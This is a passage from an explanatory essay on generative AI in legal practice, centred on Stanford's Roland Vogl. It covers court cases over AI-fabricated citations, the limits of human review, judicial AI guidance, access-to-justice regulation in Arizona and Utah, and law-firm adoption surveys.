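Such cases are now common. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Goodman reports in the *Law Society Gazette* that on 9 June 2026 it listed 1,598 cases worldwide, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the UK. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate UK list had reached 100 by late October, counting both suspected and confirmed cases.

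None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The counts also include people who represented themselves, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The cause of an error is not always clear either. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a criminal appeal brief cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer could not explain the citations and denied that generative AI had written that section. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. The court did not need to decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. It removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary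 counsel.

Some judges have concluded that fines are too weak. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Large firms make the same mistakes. In May 2026 an English judge criticised Pinsent Masons over an inaccurate citation that a junior lawyer had taken from an AI tool the firm was piloting. When the judge queried it, the junior lawyer sent an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case did not know that anyone had used AI. Goodman reports that the judge was able to read the chat transcript, which showed that the tool had repeatedly reminded the user to check citations against authoritative sources. The firm apologised and referred itself to its regulator.

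Here and in *Mata*, someone asked the model itself for an explanation, but a language model can give reasons for a false answer as fluently as for a true one.

### Checking without explaining

Vogl moved in a few sentences from how a neural network reaches an answer to how a lawyer justifies one, which is a different problem. A lawyer who wants to rely on a case can look it up, read the relevant passage and see whether a later court has overruled it. The lawyer can do this without knowing how the model found the case, just as a partner can check a junior's research without knowing what made the junior think of it. The lawyer in *State v. Smith* could not say where her citations came from, but a simple search would have shown that they did not exist.

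When Vogl spoke of lawyers explaining "yourself and your reasoning", he may have meant only that they should never sign an argument they don't understand. That is sound advice, and California's guidance has much the same effect. If so, the opacity of deep learning matters less than he suggested, because a lawyer can understand an argument without understanding how the model that drafted it works.

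Explanation matters more when the software has left something out. A memo might cite five real cases that support the client and omit a sixth, from a higher court, that goes the other way. Every citation would pass the check, but the advice would still be wrong. The duty of candour might not help, because it requires lawyers to disclose only the adverse authority they know about. The lawyer would have failed in competence instead. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that AI tools may not have access to all the relevant case law, and that lawyers can't see what is missing unless they go back to the sources.

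To find the sixth case, the lawyer needs to know which databases the tool searched, what it searched for and what it discarded. Ordinary software can keep this record, which explains the search but not the model's inner workings. Even with the record, a careful lawyer would run a separate search on any point that could decide the case. A rule engine has an advantage here because it can list every condition it applied, though it can't list a condition that its author forgot.

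Subtly wrong drafting is even harder to catch. David Howorth of Avvoka, a document automation company, contrasts an invented case, which someone can eventually detect, with a real and plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. A clause capping a supplier's liability at the fees paid might be perfectly standard yet ruinous for a client who pays small fees for a critical service. A reviewer has to know the client's business to spot the problem. Smith adds that opponents in court have a strong reason to look for mistakes, whereas an error in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. Counts of invented citations are therefore a poor measure of AI errors in contracts. Howorth thinks this review problem is growing.

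### When review becomes a formality

All these rules assume that a person will do the checking. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) doubts that this will last. Fluent, confident answers encourage lawyers to defer to them, and invented material hides how weak the reasoning is. Without a way to make scrutiny meaningful, human oversight may be mostly a formality. Gultekin-Várkonyi therefore urges strong restraint in using generative AI in law. The article argues from legal principle and examples, and does not measure how often lawyers defer to AI when they shouldn't. But the Pinsent Masons case fits the argument well, since the firm's tool repeatedly prompted for checks that the person using it did not make.

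If a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to check properly, checking them all takes five hours. A lawyer whose software drafts four briefs a day would need twenty hours of checking a day, which is more than one person can do. AI can do some of the checking, but AI checkers also miss errors and raise false alarms.

Opinion 512 offers a partial way out. A lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all, if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. How much reassurance this gives depends on the size of the sample. If 6% of the summaries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors only about one time in twenty:

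0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A sample of 50 summaries with no errors therefore shows, with about 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 6%. In a set of 1,000 contracts, nearly 60 summaries could still be wrong. That may be acceptable in a first survey of a company's contracts, but not if missing a single clause could stop a merger. California's guidance seems stricter than Opinion 512 on this point, because it holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs.

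George Triantis, the dean of Stanford Law School, told the school's magazine that there is currently "no doubt about the need for humans to be in the loop", but that the critical questions are what the human role should be today and how it will change as AI agents improve. Bar guidance tends to be more absolute. California's guidance says that a lawyer can never delegate professional judgement to AI.

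Vogl's statement that "the buck stops with the lawyer" is compatible with either view, because a lawyer can be responsible for work without inspecting all of it. A car maker is responsible for its brakes without testing every one to destruction. If AI became clearly more accurate than lawyers at some task, a lawyer could responsibly accept its work after testing samples, and still compensate the client when it failed. The lawyer would be vouching for the reliability of the process, and might be unable to explain any single result. Vogl's condition would rule out this approach even where it served clients better, and he has not said whether he would relax the condition.

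### Judges

Official guidance supports fewer uses of AI by judges than by lawyers. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administrative tasks such as writing emails, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows experiments with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases.

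That same month Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. A defence lawyer had pointed out the errors to the court, although Gultekin-Várkonyi credits the judge with detecting them. Neals later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. The episode shows how much courts depend on the parties to catch a judge's mistakes, which a party without a lawyer may not be able to do.

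Reasons matter more in a judgment than in a brief. A lawyer writes a brief to persuade, and the opponent and the judge will both test it, so how the lawyer came up with the argument makes little difference. A judgment binds people who did not choose the judge. The losing side uses its reasons to understand why it lost and decide whether to appeal, and later courts use them as guidance. If a model picked the winner and the judge then wrote a convincing justification, every citation might be correct, but the parties would still not have had the judge's own decision. Vogl's link between explanation and responsibility is therefore stronger for judges than for the lawyers he was discussing, because it matters how a judge reached the answer.

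Vogl does not appear to have made any detailed proposal on court rules or on who should be liable when AI-assisted work goes wrong. The April 2026 CodeX conference included a session on making AI reliable in courtrooms, but his published remarks on the event don't address the question.

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), co-written by Vogl's Stanford colleague Daniel Ho, finds judges' current AI options unsatisfactory and calls for a secure testing environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. It begins with an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that Supreme Court justices had asked him in a real case. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky still thought a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate at the Court. A testing environment could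 show judges how often a model makes such mistakes on their own kind of work, but not which decisions litigants are entitled to have a person make.

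## Access to justice, legal work and legal education

The bar's rules on AI protect clients, but many people in American civil courts have no lawyer. Vogl has long wanted technology to help them, and he has suggested that tools bought by law firms should eventually reach poorer users. By late 2026, legal aid groups could get some of those tools at a discount. People without a lawyer also face state restrictions on who may give legal advice. Two states have experimented with looser rules, with mixed results.

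### Vogl on access to justice

In the 2016 interview *Micha-Manuel Bues Interviews CodeX Executive Director Roland Vogl*, Bues asked Vogl which of CodeX's activities he wanted to expand. Vogl named access to justice, saying that a large portion of the US population could not afford legal services and that legal technology "can really help there".

Nine years later, on Seyfarth's podcast, Poor asked whether CodeX tries to balance its work between consumers, companies, education and the courts. "No, I think I should be more intentional about it," Vogl answered. He said he would have liked a master plan, but CodeX did not have one, and its choice of projects was partly opportunistic. CodeX has to pay the students it hires, so a partner who brings money can get a project started. That probably favours projects that companies want, since legal aid groups seldom have research budgets.

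Vogl gave a reason the imbalance might matter less than it seems. Firms may try new tools first because they have more resources than legal aid groups, but once somebody has advanced a new approach, "at least in theory, that should then spill over" to other areas.

The hedge is justified. A tool that summarises thousands of documents for a merger could help a public defender with a large case file, if the price falls far enough. But a tool built around one firm's negotiating positions is little use to a tenant facing an eviction hearing. If the tenant has no lawyer, the law may also forbid software from advising her.

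### The rules on who may practise law

Nora Freeman Engstrom and David Freeman Engstrom, who co-direct Stanford's Rhode Center on the legal profession, emphasize that last problem much more. Nora Engstrom told Stanford Law School's magazine that the rules against unlicensed people giving legal help also make it a crime for software to give it. She said that to use technology against the access crisis, "we're going to have to relax the rules that govern the profession".

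She was referring to the ban on unauthorized practice of law. States generally let anyone publish legal information but reserve legal advice for lawyers. A website can explain how much notice a landlord must give, but it may be practising law if it reviews the notice a tenant received, tells her it is invalid and drafts her defence. The boundary is unclear, which discourages companies from offering services that might cross it.

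In most states, a separate rule based on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 allows only lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees. Software costs a great deal to build before it earns anything, and a law firm can't raise that money by selling shares to outsiders, as a technology company can.

Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) describes how Arizona and Utah loosened these rules in 2020. Arizona's supreme court repealed the ownership rule and began licensing firms with outside owners. Utah's supreme court set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can get a waiver of the ownership rule, the unauthorized-practice rule or both.

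| | Arizona | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Outside owners | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a waiver |
| Legal help from software or non-lawyers | Not part of this reform | Yes, with a waiver |
| Approved businesses, 2022 | 19 | 39 |
| Approved businesses, April 2025 | 136 | 11 |

Utah's number fell because its regulators narrowed the eligibility criteria.

Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton (2025), in *Legal Innovation After Reform*, found minimal harm to consumers in Arizona or Utah. Far more customers were individuals than companies. Legal Tech News' *5 Years Into Legal Regulatory Reforms in Arizona and Utah* (2025) reports that immigrants and veterans were among those who benefited. Only Utah had nonprofits devoted to people on low incomes. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that reforming the unauthorized-practice rule matters most for the poorest.

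These findings show whom the new businesses serve, but not how many people got help they would otherwise have gone without. That difference is important in Arizona, where many of the new firms concentrate on personal injury and mass claims. Injured people could often hire a lawyer already, because injury lawyers usually take a share of the damages instead of charging up front, and another injury firm doesn't help a parent in a custody dispute. Investors are interested, though. David Engstrom estimated that 300 of the 350 people at a Phoenix conference on these firms had come because they were thinking of investing in legal businesses.

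Utah's experience fits poorly with the Engstroms' argument. The state offered to let software give legal help, but permission alone was plainly not enough. Stanford Law School reports that Utah's sandbox has not attracted the kinds of technology regulators may have hoped for. Bad timing may explain part of this, since the sandbox opened nearly three years before GPT-4 and was shrinking by the time language models had become useful. It is also due to expire in 2027, which gives companies little reason to build products around it.

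Vogl and the Engstroms are partly talking about different people. A legal aid lawyer is licensed and can use the same tools as a large firm, so the obstacles are money and time, and Vogl's spill-over could work. Someone without a lawyer needs software that will apply the law to their own facts, and a lower price doesn't make it lawful for software to do so.

### Tools for people who cannot pay

The best example of a spill-over so far came in May 2026, when Anthropic released a set of legal tools for its Claude models. Most were for firms and company legal departments, but Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) also announced large discounts for qualifying legal aid clinics, public defenders and nonprofits, and an add-on for legal clinics that handles client intake, deadlines and a supervisor's review queue. The Justice Technology Association, a trade group for companies working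 on access to justice, joined as a launch partner, according to LawSites' *Justice Technology Association Named Access to Justice Partner* (2026).

Claude users can also connect to free or low-cost services for the public. One of them, Courtroom5, guides people in all 50 states through civil cases without a lawyer, calculating their deadlines and suggesting next steps. Anthropic says roughly 80% of civil litigants appear without a lawyer. The firms and the legal aid groups got their tools on the same day, so there was little gap between Vogl's theory and practice in this case.

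There is much less evidence on whether AI helps people without lawyers than on whether firms buy it. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes one way to study whether it helps. Researchers give adults a fictional legal problem, online or at a courthouse, ask whether they would use AI to deal with it, and watch those who try it. Participants say whether they found the AI helpful and trustworthy, and what warnings they would want. In separate sessions, housing-law experts compare and rate AI answers to common questions from tenants.

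Together these methods can identify answers that are dangerous because tenants trust them and experts consider them wrong, but they can't show whether a tenant would have kept her home. To find that out, a legal aid office with more applicants than it can help could offer an AI tool to some of them by lottery and compare how many in each group missed a hearing, settled or were evicted.

### Law firms and the AI companies

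Vogl said that ChatGPT had made legal technology "something at C-level", a matter for top executives. This was an impression from his conversations with chief lawyers of Fortune 100 companies, but later events support it.

Four of the largest AI companies launched products for lawyers within five months of each other in 2026. Google followed Anthropic in August, OpenAI came next in September and Microsoft in October. As Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, points out, all four offer much the same thing: ready-made legal skills or agents, and connections to the specialist software that lawyers already have. (Midpage, which Vogl advises, supplies one of Anthropic's connections.)

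OpenAI's Astra for Law connects its GPT-6 Astra model to a search index of US cases, statutes and regulations. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, it passed the overall correctness check on 54% of 200 legal research questions, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. The comparison is a good demonstration of what better retrieval adds, but the specialised version still failed on nearly half the questions. OpenAI first offered it only to selected firms, much as Vogl would have predicted. But the index gets its case law from a nonprofit, the Free Law Project, so in this case the firms benefited from public-interest work.

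The International Legal Technology Association surveyed over 500 of its member firms and found that 94% were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier (Ambrogi, 2026, *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*).

| Using or exploring | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
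| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |

The largest firms are about four times as likely as the smallest to use or explore Harvey and about eight times as likely to use or explore Legora, both specialist AI products for lawyers. For the general-purpose products, Copilot and Claude, the ratio is only about one and a half. CoCounsel is a specialist product that has spread just as evenly, but the figures suggest that general tools reach small firms more easily than most specialist ones. This is mildly encouraging for Vogl's theory, although small firms in a technology association are still very different from a legal aid office.

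Many firms counted as "using or exploring" a product were still trying it out. Half or more of firms reported full deployment among their lawyers for only two products, Westlaw Advantage and what seems to be the free version of Copilot. For Claude, 68% were still testing or piloting. These shares must leave out firms without the product, because only 44% of all firms use or are exploring Claude. The most common uses were drafting, research, meeting notes and summaries of long documents.

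Use of Microsoft's contract tool also appears to have been light, based on the company's own figures. Ambrogi reports that about 1,800 people tried it in the six months before the launch and generated nearly 100,000 edits, an average of around 55 each, or two a week. Users kept about seven in ten edits, so they found most of the suggestions acceptable, but this doesn't show that the suggestions were right.

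Some new firms have gone much further. Crosby, launched in 2024, reviews commercial contracts in under an hour. It combines a law firm of licensed lawyers with a separate company that runs the AI. This split presumably lets investors own the software while lawyers own the firm, which would make the ownership rule less of a barrier than it seems. The lawyers stay involved in the reviews, so the ban on unauthorized practice is not much of a problem either. A business can afford to have a lawyer involved in reviewing a software licence, but the cost of a lawyer is what keeps tenants from getting legal help in the first place.

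### Jobs for junior lawyers

Vogl has been careful about the future of the profession. In Fast Company's *Don't Call Me A Lawyer* (2019), almost four years before GPT-4, he said people would always have disputes and need other people to resolve them. He did not estimate how many lawyers there would be or say what would happen to juniors, who do many of the mundane tasks he expected software to take over.

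Ethan Forrest, a senior lawyer at Anthropic, went further, telling Stanford students in January 2026 that AI now did most tasks of first- and second-year associates "better than most junior lawyers", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026). Forrest's employer sells the technology, so this is weak evidence. One useful figure from the talk is that Claude saved each lawyer in Anthropic's legal department about an hour a day.

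If an eight-hour day's work now takes seven hours, seven lawyers can do what eight did before. Whether a firm then hires fewer people depends on how much more work clients bring when legal work gets faster and cheaper. David Engstrom said in Axios' *AI Threatens Big Law's Talent Pipeline* (2026) that AI may create new business by meeting unmet needs. He also said firms were racing to "extract the knowledge of their lawyers" and build it into software, which could reduce the need for juniors.

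AI may make legal work cheaper without lowering clients' bills. In Fortune's *Will AI hold up in court?* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley predicted that clients and law firms would switch positions on hourly billing. Clients used to push for alternatives, mostly without success. Once they realise that AI can do many tasks in minutes, Lemley thinks they may ask to pay for time, while firms propose flat fees. A flat fee lets the firm keep the savings, which doesn't help people who can't afford a lawyer.

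Few figures on careers are available. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) reports that 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning US firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that 15 of them became "legal engineers". That is a tiny number for firms of this size. The one such lawyer Krajelis profiles had ten years' experience, so moves like hers reveal little about graduates looking for a first job. A count of entry-level offers over several years would be far more informative, especially if it separated firms that use AI heavily from those that don't.

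In that 2019 article, Vogl described legal engineers as people who work out which parts of a legal service to automate and when to pass a matter to a human decision-maker. Seven years later, in 2026, the consultant Mary O'Carroll gave Krajelis a similar definition, calling them the people who can translate legal work into working systems.

### Training lawyers

Vogl told Bues in 2016 that law schools let their students down if they leave out legal technology. He did not insist on either separate courses or lessons within existing ones. A contracts class, for example, could cover contract management software. In his course with Genesereth, law, business and engineering students build projects together, many on problems supplied by companies.

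By 2019 Vogl thought that about 80% of law students needed to become more sophisticated users of technology, perhaps starting in first-year classes, and that the other 20% could learn to build new systems. Forrest wanted far more radical change, and said law students should not be taking tests or traditional classes at all.

CodeX's hackathons on language models and law mostly benefit the people who build the tools. Mixed teams have about a day to make a working tool. Around 400 people took part in 2024, almost double the number in 2023, and more than 600 in 2026, according to Stanford Law School. Vogl said in 2024 that the event had brought in "a whole group of new people, including law students". Winning entries in 2024 included a tool that helped veterans claim disability benefits and another that checked contracts for company mergers. A 2026 winner helped victims of online harassment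 capture evidence. However, attendance only measures enthusiasm, and a winning prototype may never reach users.

In September 2026 Stanford Law School's *The Rise of Legal Engineering* announced a two-week academy for about 50 experienced lawyers and executives, to start in summer 2027. The article quotes the dean and several colleagues but not Vogl. The academy will emphasise building things, as Vogl did, but it won't include the first-year students he wanted to reach early.

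Lemley told Fortune that lawyers develop an instinct for legal argument by "getting the reps in", and he worries that AI may deprive students and junior lawyers of skills they used to acquire by reading large numbers of cases and statutes. He does not oppose the technology; he supported CodeX in its early days and was behind Lex Machina, the first company to spin off from Stanford Law School.

His colleagues Nyarko and Ma have a partial answer. Their lab is developing what Ma calls a flight simulator, which takes students and new associates through legal processes. With the law firm Three Crowns, they have also built Atelier, which lets users practise cross-examination against an AI. The collaboration came out of a CodeX panel in 2022. Hugh Carlson, the firm's chief executive, said that by 2023 or 2024 the market was full of legal technology but had nothing to train associates. Because the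 tools use open-source code and public data, law schools could have them too.

The case for simulators is convincing for skills that juniors rarely get to practise. A new associate may wait years to question a real witness, and mistakes made with an AI don't harm a client's case. Lemley, however, was concerned with reading and analysis, which juniors used to practise constantly at their clients' expense. A simulator could replace some of that practice only if juniors had to find the relevant cases and build the argument themselves, without AI. Law professors preferred AI answers in the 2026 blind study, which suggests that a model could give good feedback on such exercises. Stanford Law School reports an award and positive feedback from the firms testing the tools, but neither measures whether young lawyers analyse cases better afterwards. Firms would also have to pay for the practice hours,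 because clients won't.
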